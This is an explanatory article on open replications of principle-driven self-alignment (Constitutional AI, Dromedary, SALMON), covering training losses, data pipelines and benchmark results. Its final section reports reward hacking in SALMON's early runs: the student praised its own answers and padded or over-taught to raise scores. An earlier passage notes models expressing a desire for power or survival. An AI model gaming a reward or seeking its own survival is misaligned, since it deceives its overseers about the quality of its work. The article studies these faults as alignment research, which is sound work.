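# Open-source replications of principle-driven self-alignment on different base models

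## Where a language model enters principle-driven alignment

Principle-driven self-alignment is a way of turning a language model into an assistant with very little human labeling. People write a short list of rules for how the assistant should answer, called the principles or the constitution. A language model then produces most of the training material under those rules: it writes answers, criticizes and rewrites them, or judges which of two answers fits a rule better. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the best-known version in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. Other groups have since repeated and altered the idea on models with openly available weights. Dromedary used LLaMA-65B, its successor Dromedary-2 used Llama 2 70B, and the company Hugging Face published a recipe for Mistral 7B. (The number in such names is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

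The principles in these projects fill a page or two, and a language model writes nearly all the rest of the training data. This raises the question of how much of the finished assistant's behavior comes from the principles and how much comes from the model that wrote the data.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The simplest form of this further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer gathers prompts with answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers.

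SFT needs good answers to copy. Preference training needs only comparisons. Its raw material is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt with a mark on the better one. When people supply the marks and reinforcement learning follows, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Training minimizes this loss:

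$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other, and it grows as that gap narrows or reverses.

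Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the model toward answers that score higher. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward odd answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

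Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They began from the objective that PPO pursues, reward minus the penalty for drifting, and wrote down its exact solution. The ideal model gives each answer its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward $r$ gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left is the DPO loss:

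$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point. Training aims to make the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start and the other answer less likely, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. It uses a fixed set of pairs, without sampling new answers.

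Neither formula contains a principle, so in a pipeline that uses these losses, the written rules reach the trained model only through the text of the answers and the label marking the better one. The loss treats every label as correct, so a wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction. SALMON, the method behind Dromedary-2, differs in that it gives the principles to the reward model as text. For DPO, the pairs should ideally come from the starting model itself. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. Training one model on pairs that another model wrote creates the same kind of mismatch.

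### Constitutional AI in 2022

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the original procedure in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels about harm. They started with a chat model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would usually comply with harmful requests.

The first stage runs on red-team prompts, which are requests meant to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a base model generated another 140,335 in imitation. In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the helpful model recommends an app. The pipeline then appends an instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the same model writes a critique, noting that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.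 A further instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advises against the hacking. Each pair of critique and revision instructions counts as one principle. The pipeline ran four rounds per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round, which produced roughly 730,000 revisions. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on all of these revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 harmless prompts, which kept the fine-tuned model useful.

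In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model, normally a base model, is given the conversation, one principle from a second set of 16, and the two answers as options A and B. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label. Using these probabilities directly worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. A reward model is then trained on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The last step is reinforcement learning against that reward model.

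Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation, and Bai and colleagues converted their choices into Elo scores. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary on the deeplearning.ai site, gives approximate values. On harmlessness, the constitutional model scored about 120, a model trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm about 0, and a model trained only for helpfulness about -50. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 120 points means winning about two comparisons in three. The gap between the constitutional model and the helpfulness-only model was much smaller on helpfulness, where they scored around 110 and 145. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. This favored the constitutional model because the model trained with human harm labels often gave canned refusals.

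Bai and colleagues used human ratings to train the helpful model that wrote the first-stage answers, critiques and revisions, and again in the helpfulness comparisons. These ratings are outside supervision, a term that also covers the outputs of another already aligned model when they enter a pipeline described as self-alignment. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued in the Dromedary paper, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, that self-critique requires this RLHF warm-up. Bai and colleagues, however, expected that extensive prompting of a base model could supply the helpfulness too, and left this for future work.

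### What model size changed

The paper tested several sizes of model, up to 52 billion parameters, and size mattered differently for different parts of the work.

Larger base models were better at judging which of two answers was more helpful, honest or harmless. The HHH Eval, an earlier set of 221 answer pairs, tests this ability, but by 2022 the best models scored well above 90% on it. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder pairs and tested models on all 438. The base models answered them as multiple-choice questions, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped the larger ones significantly. Bai and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and expected from the trend with size that models larger than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with it.

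Bai and colleagues compared revisions that followed a critique with revisions that the model wrote directly, using one 52-billion-parameter reward model to score both for harmlessness. Critiques raised the score for small models. For large models, they report no noticeable difference in the text, although they describe critiques as "always slightly better" in the chart's caption. Many of the large model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still less harmful than the original answers. Perhaps a large model can rewrite well enough from the instruction alone, while a small one needs the problem spelled out first. If so, someone working with a small model should be cautious about dropping the critique step to save computation.

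The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. But many of the 16 principles were near-paraphrases of each other, so this is weaker evidence against the principles than it looks. Changing their content did change behavior. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a 175-billion-parameter assistant with a constitution built around doing what is best for humanity. It was much less likely than the ordinary constitutional model to express a desire for power or survival. A vague principle leaves more for the model to interpret, however, and only the largest models could generalize from such a short constitution. Detailed constitutions also gave finer control over particular harms.

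Principle-driven alignment may not work below a certain model size. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related ability. They gave chat models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, questions that invite a stereotyped answer, with and without a request to avoid bias. The request began to work at 22 billion parameters. At 175 billion, the request plus a step of written reasoning cut the bias score by 84%. They proposed that a model must be able to follow instructions and must have learned what counts as harm or bias. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. The 22-billion figure also comes from a single family of models, all trained with RLHF, and from a test in which the instruction comes before the answer, whereas critique and revision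 repair an existing answer. The figure is therefore a reason for care with a 7-billion-parameter generator, but it does not rule one out.

### Five jobs for a model

A language model can do five jobs in this kind of pipeline. The wifi request shows how a weak model could do each one badly.

- Writing prompts. A weak prompt writer might turn out a thousand rewordings of the wifi question and nothing about fraud or poisons. It might also drift to how to reset a router, where there is no harm to correct.
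- Answering. A raw base model might continue the request as a forum thread and never answer it. A very cautious chat model fails in the opposite way: it refuses at once, and the critique has nothing to work on.
- Critiquing and revising. The critique might praise the answer for its friendly tone. The revision might add a warning that hacking is illegal and leave the name of the app in place, and fine-tuning would then teach exactly that mixture.
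- Labeling. Offered the app recommendation and a refusal, a weak judge might choose the recommendation because it is more responsive to the question, or because it happened to be option A.
- Being trained. Even with perfect data, a weak model might learn only that the word "wifi" calls for a refusal, and then turn away someone who wants to secure their own network.

The generator answers, critiques and revises, the labeler picks the better answer, and the student learns from the data. One model may fill all three roles, or several models may share them. In Constitutional AI, the first-stage generator was a helpful chat model, while the labeler and the initial student were normally base models.

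Some of these failures occurred even at Anthropic's scale. Bai and colleagues found their model writing critiques where revisions belonged, which they fixed by putting worked examples in the prompt. After too much reinforcement learning, their student models added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to answers on most red-team prompts. Kundu and colleagues wrote that the details of the response-generating model play "a crucial role". They deliberately used a helpful model partway through its RLHF training because its answers were more varied than those of a fully trained one, so a pair was more likely to contain a real difference for the labeler to judge, rather than the same polite refusal twice.

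In critique and revision, the revision must also earn a higher alignment score than the answer it replaces, a minimum condition that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes as an inequality. The condition matters because the 2022 pipeline fine-tunes on revisions from every round, so if the generator often fails to meet it, the student is trained on the generator's mistakes.

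### Dependence on the base model

Dependence on the base model is the change in the trained assistant when a different model does one or more of these jobs while the principles, prompts, training procedure and tests stay fixed. It covers changes in how often the assistant complies with harmful requests, how useful it is on ordinary ones, and how it words refusals.

The base model's effect is hard to measure. A stronger base model will usually yield a better assistant under any method, so a fair comparison needs each model's change from its starting score as well as its final score. When the same model serves as generator, labeler and student, replacing it changes all three roles at once. Finding out which of them mattered requires swapping the generator while keeping the student, or the reverse.

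The answer matters to anyone who regenerates training data from the same document for each new model. Anthropic does something close to this by having Claude use the company's constitution to write synthetic conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions. The current text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes its own role in training as crucial. If the result depends little on the model generating the data, a developer can reuse the document with the next model and expect roughly the same character. If it depends heavily on that model, each new generator will produce a somewhat different assistant, and safety tests on the previous version will be a poor guide to the new one. Anthropic also revises the constitution over time, so a change in behavior between two versions of Claude could come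 from the edits or from the new model. A small team moving a published recipe from Mistral 7B to a newer base model has a simpler version of this problem because it can keep the principles unchanged.

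## Generating answers from a raw base model: Dromedary

Dromedary started from a raw base model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, whereas the Constitutional AI pipeline started from a model that human ratings had already made helpful. In a procedure that Sun and colleagues call SELF-ALIGN, LLaMA-65B wrote prompts, answered them with a list of principles in its context, and was then fine-tuned on its own answers. The procedure has no critique, revision or labeler. The Dromedary team, from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, ran the training in April and May 2023.

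The Dromedary paper reports that people contributed fewer than 300 lines of text: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used about 77,000 annotations. If that count of lines is fair, almost everything else in the finished assistant came from LLaMA.

### Writing the prompts

The first stage uses an existing method, Self-Instruct, to generate 267,597 prompts from 175 tasks that people wrote. LLaMA, the base model, reads some of the tasks and continues the list with new ones. Poor or repetitive tasks are removed, and the rest join the pool that the next round draws on. A base model can do this because continuing a list is still text prediction.

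Sun and colleagues then added a second batch of prompts. They listed 20 types of question that should be hard for a fixed model, such as questions about future events, real-time information or the law, and wrote one sample question for each. They used LLaMA to generate topics for each type, ten at a time. After removing duplicates, they gave it 20 pairs of topic and type as hints and asked for 20 new instructions that a machine learning model would fail to answer or get wrong. This produced another 99,121 prompts.

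The Dromedary paper calls this batch red-teaming, but it has little in common with the red-team prompts in Constitutional AI. The 20 sample questions include who will win the 2028 presidential election, what the best diet is, and how gift-giving works in Japan. None is a request for help with anything harmful. The closest is about what to do if you see someone stealing from a store. The batch mainly tests whether an assistant recognizes what it cannot know. LLaMA could still have written requests for help with a crime, but nothing in the recipe pushed it to write many.

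### Answering with the rules in view

To answer a prompt, LLaMA receives the 16 principles, the five worked examples and then the prompt. Sun and colleagues brainstormed the principles, borrowing from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. Some principles cover conduct, such as discouraging illegal or harmful activity, admitting ignorance and presenting both sides of a controversy. Others cover form, such as giving the steps before the answer, or reciting the relevant paragraphs when a question concerns something in Wikipedia. A few are facts about the model, such as its lack of real-time information and its 2021 knowledge cutoff, so anyone using the list with another base model has to check them again.

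Each worked example contains a question, a line of "internal thoughts" naming the rules that apply, and an answer. In one, a user asks about the weather. In its internal thoughts, the assistant notes that the question calls for current information and cites rule 3 (be helpful), rule 7 (candor) and rule 9 (no real-time data). It then answers that it has no weather sensors and offers two numbered suggestions: a weather site or app, or the news.

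One prompt that LLaMA had to answer by itself was a request for directions from the Regency hotel to the mall. LLaMA first wrote a thought that the user wanted directions, which require real-time information, so rule 9 applied. It then wrote that it had no access to GPS or traffic data and gave two numbered suggestions, using a navigation app or asking a local resident.

The reply follows the weather example almost phrase for phrase. Rule 9 covers only the fact that the assistant is static and cannot provide live information. It does not mention numbered suggestions, and directions to a mall hardly depend on live data. LLaMA appears to have used the nearest example as a template and filled in the details, including the rule number. The examples therefore seem to have shaped this answer at least as much as the principles did.

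There is a stronger case that the principles shaped LLaMA's responses to harmful requests, because none of the five worked examples contains one. The examples cover a future president, a private individual, a sorting program, the weather, and alpacas. To produce a refusal, LLaMA had only the wording of rule 1 and the general form of the example answers. In one published sample, a user asks which narcotic is the most lethal. LLaMA's thoughts describe narcotics as illegal and cite rule 1, and the answer is a flat refusal. The rule therefore worked without a demonstration, but clumsily, since a drug counselor might ask the same factual question. LLaMA also had to determine what counts as harmful on its own.

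LLaMA could cite a rule without following it. When asked to write about its family, it cited rule 10, to request clarification, but didn't request any. When asked for startups founded by former Google, Amazon and Facebook engineers, it referred to Wikipedia and listed Amazon Web Services, a division of Amazon. Sun and colleagues hand-picked these samples as illustrations, so the ordinary output was presumably no better.

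The choice of prompts also determines how often each rule is used. The Self-Instruct prompts tended to trigger the rules on reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creative writing, while prompts from the 20 special types tended to trigger those on knowledge recitation and balance. The student model will learn little from a rule that few prompts trigger, however well it is worded.

### What the filter removed

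Not every answer went into training. A filter cut the 366,718 prompts to 258,878 pairs of prompt and answer.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Pairs kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 267,597 | 191,628 | 72% |
| 20 special question types | 99,121 | 67,250 | 68% |
| Total | 366,718 | 258,878 | 71% |

Sun and colleagues say only that the filter removed low-quality responses. *Training Experiences*, the guide in the project's code repository, lists a script that merges and filters answers for the later Llama 2 version, but it does not give the rules either. The missing 29% is therefore hard to interpret. LLaMA may have written nonsense, left out the line of thoughts, or continued past its answer into an invented next question, as base models tend to do. It may also have hit the length limit in mid-sentence, which would be due more to the length of the prompt than to any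 weakness in LLaMA. If the filter dropped these cut-off answers, it would also have favored short ones.

A 65-billion-parameter model prompted with 16 rules and five examples produced more than 100,000 answers that its developers excluded from training. The student learned from a selected sample of the generator's answers, so some of what looks like adherence to principles could result from the selection. The filter also reflects someone's view of a good answer, which makes it a form of human guidance that the 300-line count omits.

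Researchers who repeat the method on a new base model can use the share of answers the filter keeps as an easy early measure of the generator, provided that the filter stays the same and records why it rejected each answer. Without those reasons, a drop from 71% on LLaMA to, say, 50% on a smaller model could mean that the answers were worse or just longer.

### Training with the rules removed

In the third stage, called principle engraving, Sun and colleagues remove the principles, examples and internal thoughts, then fine-tune the original LLaMA-65B on the remaining prompts and answers. This trains the model to reproduce, from the user's prompt alone, answers that the generator wrote with the principles and examples in its context. If it works, the model no longer needs the 16 principles and five example conversations alongside every user's message.

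Training updated only small matrices added to the model's attention layers, a technique called LoRA, and left the original weights frozen. One pass over the data took about 335 steps of 768 examples each. The researchers also mixed in 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, to teach the model its name and origin. Vicuna is a chatbot built by training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. These pairs fall outside the 300-line count too. They probably had little effect on the model's values, but they show why it helps to check a pipeline's files before accepting its headline figure for human input.

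Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model beat the base model prompted with the full principles on alignment benchmarks. They suggest that training directly on good answers generalizes in a way that prompting does not. This would matter to someone deciding whether to train at all, since prompting takes almost no work to set up. Their HHH Eval results omit the prompted model, so the size of the gain on that test is unknown.

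### A short context window and a fourth stage

LLaMA shaped the recipe most visibly through its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The window holds 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the principles and worked examples took up about 1,800 of them. Sun and colleagues therefore capped each output at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which presumably included the internal thoughts. They also saved tokens by calling the assistant "Watson" instead of "Dromedary" in this prompt and swapping the names afterwards.

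The engraved model gave terse answers and sometimes recited passages from Wikipedia without addressing the question. The terseness probably comes partly from the cap and partly from the worked examples, most of which are only a few lines long. The model seems to have recited passages because it applied rule 8, which calls for reciting related paragraphs, too widely.

The fourth stage, verbose cloning, is meant to fix both faults. The researchers give the engraved model a new prompt describing a version of it, "Dromedary (extensive)", that writes long, well-organized answers. This prompt leaves out the 16 rules and the five examples, which makes room for answers of up to 512 tokens. The model then answers the whole pool of prompts again. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA-65B on the resulting 358,777 answers, again starting from the original base weights.

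The filtered answers were therefore used to train only the teacher, not the final Dromedary. The teacher then answered prompts from the whole pool, so roughly 100,000 of the prompts in the last dataset must be ones whose first answers the filter had rejected. The final model's training answers came directly from a fine-tuned assistant, as in Constitutional AI, but this assistant had been trained on LLaMA's own answers.

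When Llama 2 extended the context window to about 4,000 tokens, Sun and colleagues dropped the fourth stage for Dromedary-2 and still reported better performance. They had also rewritten the worked examples to encourage fuller answers, so the longer window may be only part of the reason they could drop the stage.

Even after four stages, the model failed on two questions that the worked examples had covered almost exactly. Asked about today's weather in New York, it replied with the city's population and land area. Asked who Zhiqing Sun is (the paper's first author), it made up a computer scientist born in 1966 who teaches at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Every time the generator wrote an answer, its prompt included examples of admitting to having no weather data and asking for more detail about an unknown person, but the student model did not reproduce this behavior.

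The two bad replies open in nearly the same words as the alpaca example, which demonstrates reciting from Wikipedia. Once the rules are gone from the prompt, the student model has only the question to indicate which kind of answer fits, and a question containing a famous city or a personal name resembles a request for an encyclopedia entry. Raw LLaMA also invented answers to both questions, so the training replaced one wrong answer with another. Anyone repeating the recipe can easily check for this by asking the finished model the questions from the worked examples, with the examples removed.

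### Scores against models on the same base

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on the HHH Eval, which has about 50 answer pairs in each of four categories. They showed the model both answers as options A and B, compared the probabilities it gave to the two letters, and repeated this with the options swapped to cancel any preference for one position. The comparison included LLaMA-65B, which is Dromedary's base model, and Alpaca-65B, which they trained from the same base with the same LoRA technique. Alpaca-65B is a reproduction of a Stanford model that learned from 52,000 answers by OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003.

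| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca-65B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Dromedary after stage three | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Dromedary after stage four | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Nearly all of Dromedary's gain is in harmlessness. On about 50 pairs, its lead of 0.15 over Alpaca amounts to seven or eight answers, while its leads of 0.01 or 0.02 in the other columns amount to one answer or less. The test prompt cannot explain the gain over LLaMA, because LLaMA was given the same prompt, including a passage about user safety and redirecting harmful requests. Fine-tuning therefore contributed to the gain, even though the recipe had no worked example for harmlessness and few prompts targeting it. Rule 1 may be responsible.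 A general tendency to decline, learned from answers about the weather and the future, might also raise the score if the better answer in a pair is often the more cautious one.

The HHH Eval tests whether a model can pick the better answer, which doesn't show that it can write one. Sun and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate, but they published sample answers. Asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, Alpaca listed stolen passwords, malware and phishing, while Dromedary declined and described the legal penalties. Text-Davinci-003, which had written all of Alpaca's training answers, also declined. Perhaps Alpaca's 52,000 prompts contained too few requests of this kind for its teacher's refusals to appear in the training data. If so, a student model can't be relied on to learn its teacher's refusals unless the training prompts include requests that the teacher would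 refuse.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.83 after the fourth stage is an example of what Sun and colleagues call the "verbose tax". Training for longer answers improved the writing but lowered scores on several multiple-choice tests. On the HHH Eval, the drop is about four answers out of roughly 200, nearly all in the "other" category, with harmlessness and honesty unchanged. The effect may well be real, since they saw it on more than one benchmark, but this table is a weak reason to skip the stage.

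Results were more mixed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false claims. When the models wrote out their answers, specially trained models classified 57% of LLaMA-65B's as truthful, 47% of Alpaca-65B's and 74% of the engraved Dromedary's. The figures for answers that were both truthful and informative were 53%, 47% and 57%. The engraved model therefore gave true but uninformative answers 17% of the time, which fits a model that had learned to decline requests for directions. Most of its lead over LLaMA in truthfulness came from these noncommittal answers. The fourth stage raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative to 61%, though the truthful share fell slightly to 72%. Vicuna scored 84% on both measures with 13 billion parameters, a fifth of Dromedary's size.

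Dromedary scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, higher than GPT-4. But the two scores are hard to compare, because Sun and colleagues ranked the options by asking Dromedary separately whether each one was true or false, and took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report.

The last test used open-ended questions from the Vicuna project, with GPT-4 grading the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Dromedary beat Text-Davinci-003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did comparatively well on reasoning, coding and mathematics, and badly on knowledge, role-play and writing, where a good answer needs more organization. The Alpaca answers came from the Vicuna project's collection, not the 65-billion-parameter reproduction, so the comparison with Alpaca does not have the same controls as the one on the HHH Eval. In the main comparison, Dromedary's prompt also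 included two example conversations, one borrowed from Vicuna.

The losses to Vicuna show what Dromedary gave up by avoiding outside supervision. Vicuna learned how to organize an answer from tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations, and ChatGPT had itself been trained with a large amount of human feedback. Dromedary had only the answers that LLaMA could write from five examples. In early 2023, copying an aligned model was the better way to get a pleasant chatbot, but it only works if an aligned model already exists.

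### One base model and one list of principles

Alpaca-65B is the most useful control in the paper because it holds the base model fixed. It shows that not every kind of instruction training would have made LLaMA-65B just as harmless. But the two datasets differ in their prompts, their size (52,000 answers against about 259,000 for the engraved model), who wrote the answers, and whether principles were used, so the 0.15 difference in harmlessness can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

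To isolate the effect of the principles, one would delete the 16 rules and all references to them, keep LLaMA, the five examples and the rest of the prompts, and generate the answers again. A narrower experiment would delete only rule 1 and check whether the harmlessness score drops. Sun and colleagues ran neither experiment, but they list adding and removing specific principles as future work, along with human evaluation. The effect of the examples needs to be tested in the same way, since the reply about directions closely copied the one about the weather.

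The limits that the Dromedary paper acknowledges come mostly from LLaMA. Dromedary inherits the gaps and outdated facts in the base model's knowledge, and it may pass on biases from the pretraining data. It also follows the principles inconsistently, inventing facts where rule 7 calls for an admission of ignorance. This problem is connected to the knowledge gaps, because following rule 7 requires the model to distinguish what it knows from what merely seems plausible, and no stage of the procedure teaches it to do that. A stronger base model might therefore follow the rule better with the same list of principles.

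The original work used only one base model, so it does not show how the 16 principles would fare on another. Among later projects, *I-SHEEP* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It classes Dromedary as a one-time alignment process and proposes repeating the cycle of generating data and training on it. *I-SHEEP* reports significant gains over a single round on both Qwen and Llama models. But it treats Dromedary as equivalent to its own first round, so it compares one round with several and does not test the 16 principles on different base models.

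The original code release of IBM's *Dromedary* covers only LLaMA and includes no runs that leave out a principle or a stage. The updated guide, *Training Experiences*, adds Llama 2 70B, but the prompts and worked examples also changed, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the base model.

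## Training a reward model that reads principles: SALMON

The first Dromedary learned only by imitating answers, without comparing better ones with worse ones, so it could learn a fault that LLaMA repeated across thousands of answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added this comparison in *SALMON*. They kept SELF-ALIGN, the first Dromedary's method of answering with the rules in the prompt, as an opening stage. They then trained a reward model on the fine-tuned model's own judgments of which answers were better, and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant, built on Llama 2 70B, is Dromedary-2.

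SALMON's instructable reward model takes the principles as text input, along with the prompt and the answer. The same answer can score high under one list of principles and low under another, and people can edit the list without retraining the reward model. In Constitutional AI, the reward model's input doesn't include the principles, so changing one requires relabeling the data and retraining the reward model.

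### Turning two answers into a label

The fine-tuned Llama 2 first writes two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts. These are the opening messages of conversations in OpenAssistant, a public dataset written by volunteers. The same model then acts as labeler. It reads the prompt, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and the pipeline records how probable it finds each letter as the next token. It then repeats the question with the answers in the opposite order. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and principle $p$, the score is

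$$s_p = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{A}\mid y_1,y_2,p)}{P(\text{B}\mid y_1,y_2,p)} + \log\frac{P(\text{B}\mid y_2,y_1,p)}{P(\text{A}\mid y_2,y_1,p)}\right]$$

where the answer listed first is option A. A positive score means that $y_1$ fits the principle better. As in the first Dromedary's HHH Eval runs, swapping the order cancels any preference for one letter.

Each pair gets a score under each of ten principles, including concise, ethical, specific, creative and comprehensive. Every principle also has a negative version. For example, the negative version of the concise principle is that the response should avoid addressing the task. To build one training example, the pipeline samples a few principles and negates some of them at random, which reverses the sign of their scores. The sampled principle with the largest difference in either direction alone determines the label.

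Sun and colleagues work through a case with three sampled principles, one of them negated. They simplify by giving each answer its own score.

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The negated ethical principle has the widest gap between the answers, so answer A is preferred. The reward model then receives the prompt, the answers and three guidelines, one of which is now that the AI should avoid content that is free from harmful material. It is trained to score A higher under those guidelines.

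Without the negation, the label would go to B, even though A is more concise and more specific. Adding up the three differences would have produced a tie. The largest-gap rule avoids ties, but the reward model's input ends by stating that a good response should meet all of the criteria, while the label reflects only one, which the reward model has to infer. The rule also means that a confident labeling error about ethics can override two sound judgments about style.

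The negations train the reward model to use the principles. The same prompt and two answers can appear with the ethical principle in one example and its negation in another, with opposite labels. A reward model whose scores did not depend on the principles could not fit both examples. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, with the sampled principles added to the input.

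The reward model has the same architecture as the base model, except that a final layer turns its last internal state into a single number. Sun and colleagues pre-trained it on 320,000 existing preference pairs before training it on these synthetic labels.

### Reinforcement learning with three principles at a time

During PPO, the student answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer under three principles, drawn at random from a new list of 14. The list repeats several of the labeling principles and adds others, such as protecting privacy and handling numbers carefully. Sun and colleagues raised the odds of drawing the consistent-reasoning principle for reasoning prompts and the ethical principle for red-team prompts. They usually got the best results after 100 to 200 PPO steps.

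The reported count of 31 principles combines these 14 with the 17 rules in the SELF-ALIGN prompt. It excludes the labeling principles that do not recur among the 14, all the negative versions, and three rules that the researchers wrote later to stop reward hacking. The full total is still small, but repeating the work would require writing more than 31 sentences.

Two further rewards come from outside the reward model. One is a bonus for replying in the user's language, which an automatic detector checks. The other depends on length. For general questions, an answer earns up to 5 points in proportion to its length, with the maximum at 1,024 tokens. For reasoning questions, a long answer loses up to 2 points. Sun and colleagues added the length bonus because their labeler, which had no RLHF training, sometimes has trouble identifying the more helpful answer, and because users and well-aligned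 assistants tend to prefer longer answers.

The length bonus reflects a human judgment about what readers like, and it makes up for a weakness in the labeler. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because GPT-4 graded the main chatbot tests and may also favor longer answers. There is no PPO run without the bonus, so some of the improvement credited to the principles could come from longer answers.

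### Stopping reward hacking with a sentence

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the answer. In early runs, the student did this by giving high-level advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praising its own answer at the end, and over-teaching, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a math problem. In ordinary RLHF, developers counter such habits by collecting fresh human comparisons of the student's latest answers. Sun and colleagues instead kept the same reward model and wrote one additional principle against each habit, such as a rule that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response.

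SALMON tested the self-praise rule on Anthropic's human preference data about helpfulness, adding to one answer a sentence that calls it helpful, accurate and safe. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice. SALMON does not specify which answer received the sentence, but it was presumably the worse one, since several judges fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model in the last two rows is Dromedary-2 before PPO, the same model that served as the labeler.

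| Judge | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness with self-praise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model after pre-training only | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON reward model, harmlessness principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON reward model, rules against reward hacking | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
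| Fine-tuned model, asked which answer is more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |

Adding the new rules raised accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8% and lowered the score on the ordinary helpfulness test by about two points. None of the ten labeling principles mentions self-praise, so the reward model was applying a rule it had never trained on, which is the paper's best evidence that it reads the principles.

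The reward model most likely learned this weakness from the labeler's judgments. The table shows that the labeler chose correctly about 20% of the time when an answer praised itself. The reward model scored 56.3% after pre-training on existing preferences, but only 17.3% under the helpfulness principles after training on the labeler's judgments.

The repair required a person to read the outputs, notice the pattern and describe it. This takes much less work than weekly rounds of human comparisons, but it fixes only the habits that somebody notices. Sun and colleagues call the three rules "markedly effective" during reinforcement learning, although they report no matched PPO run without them.

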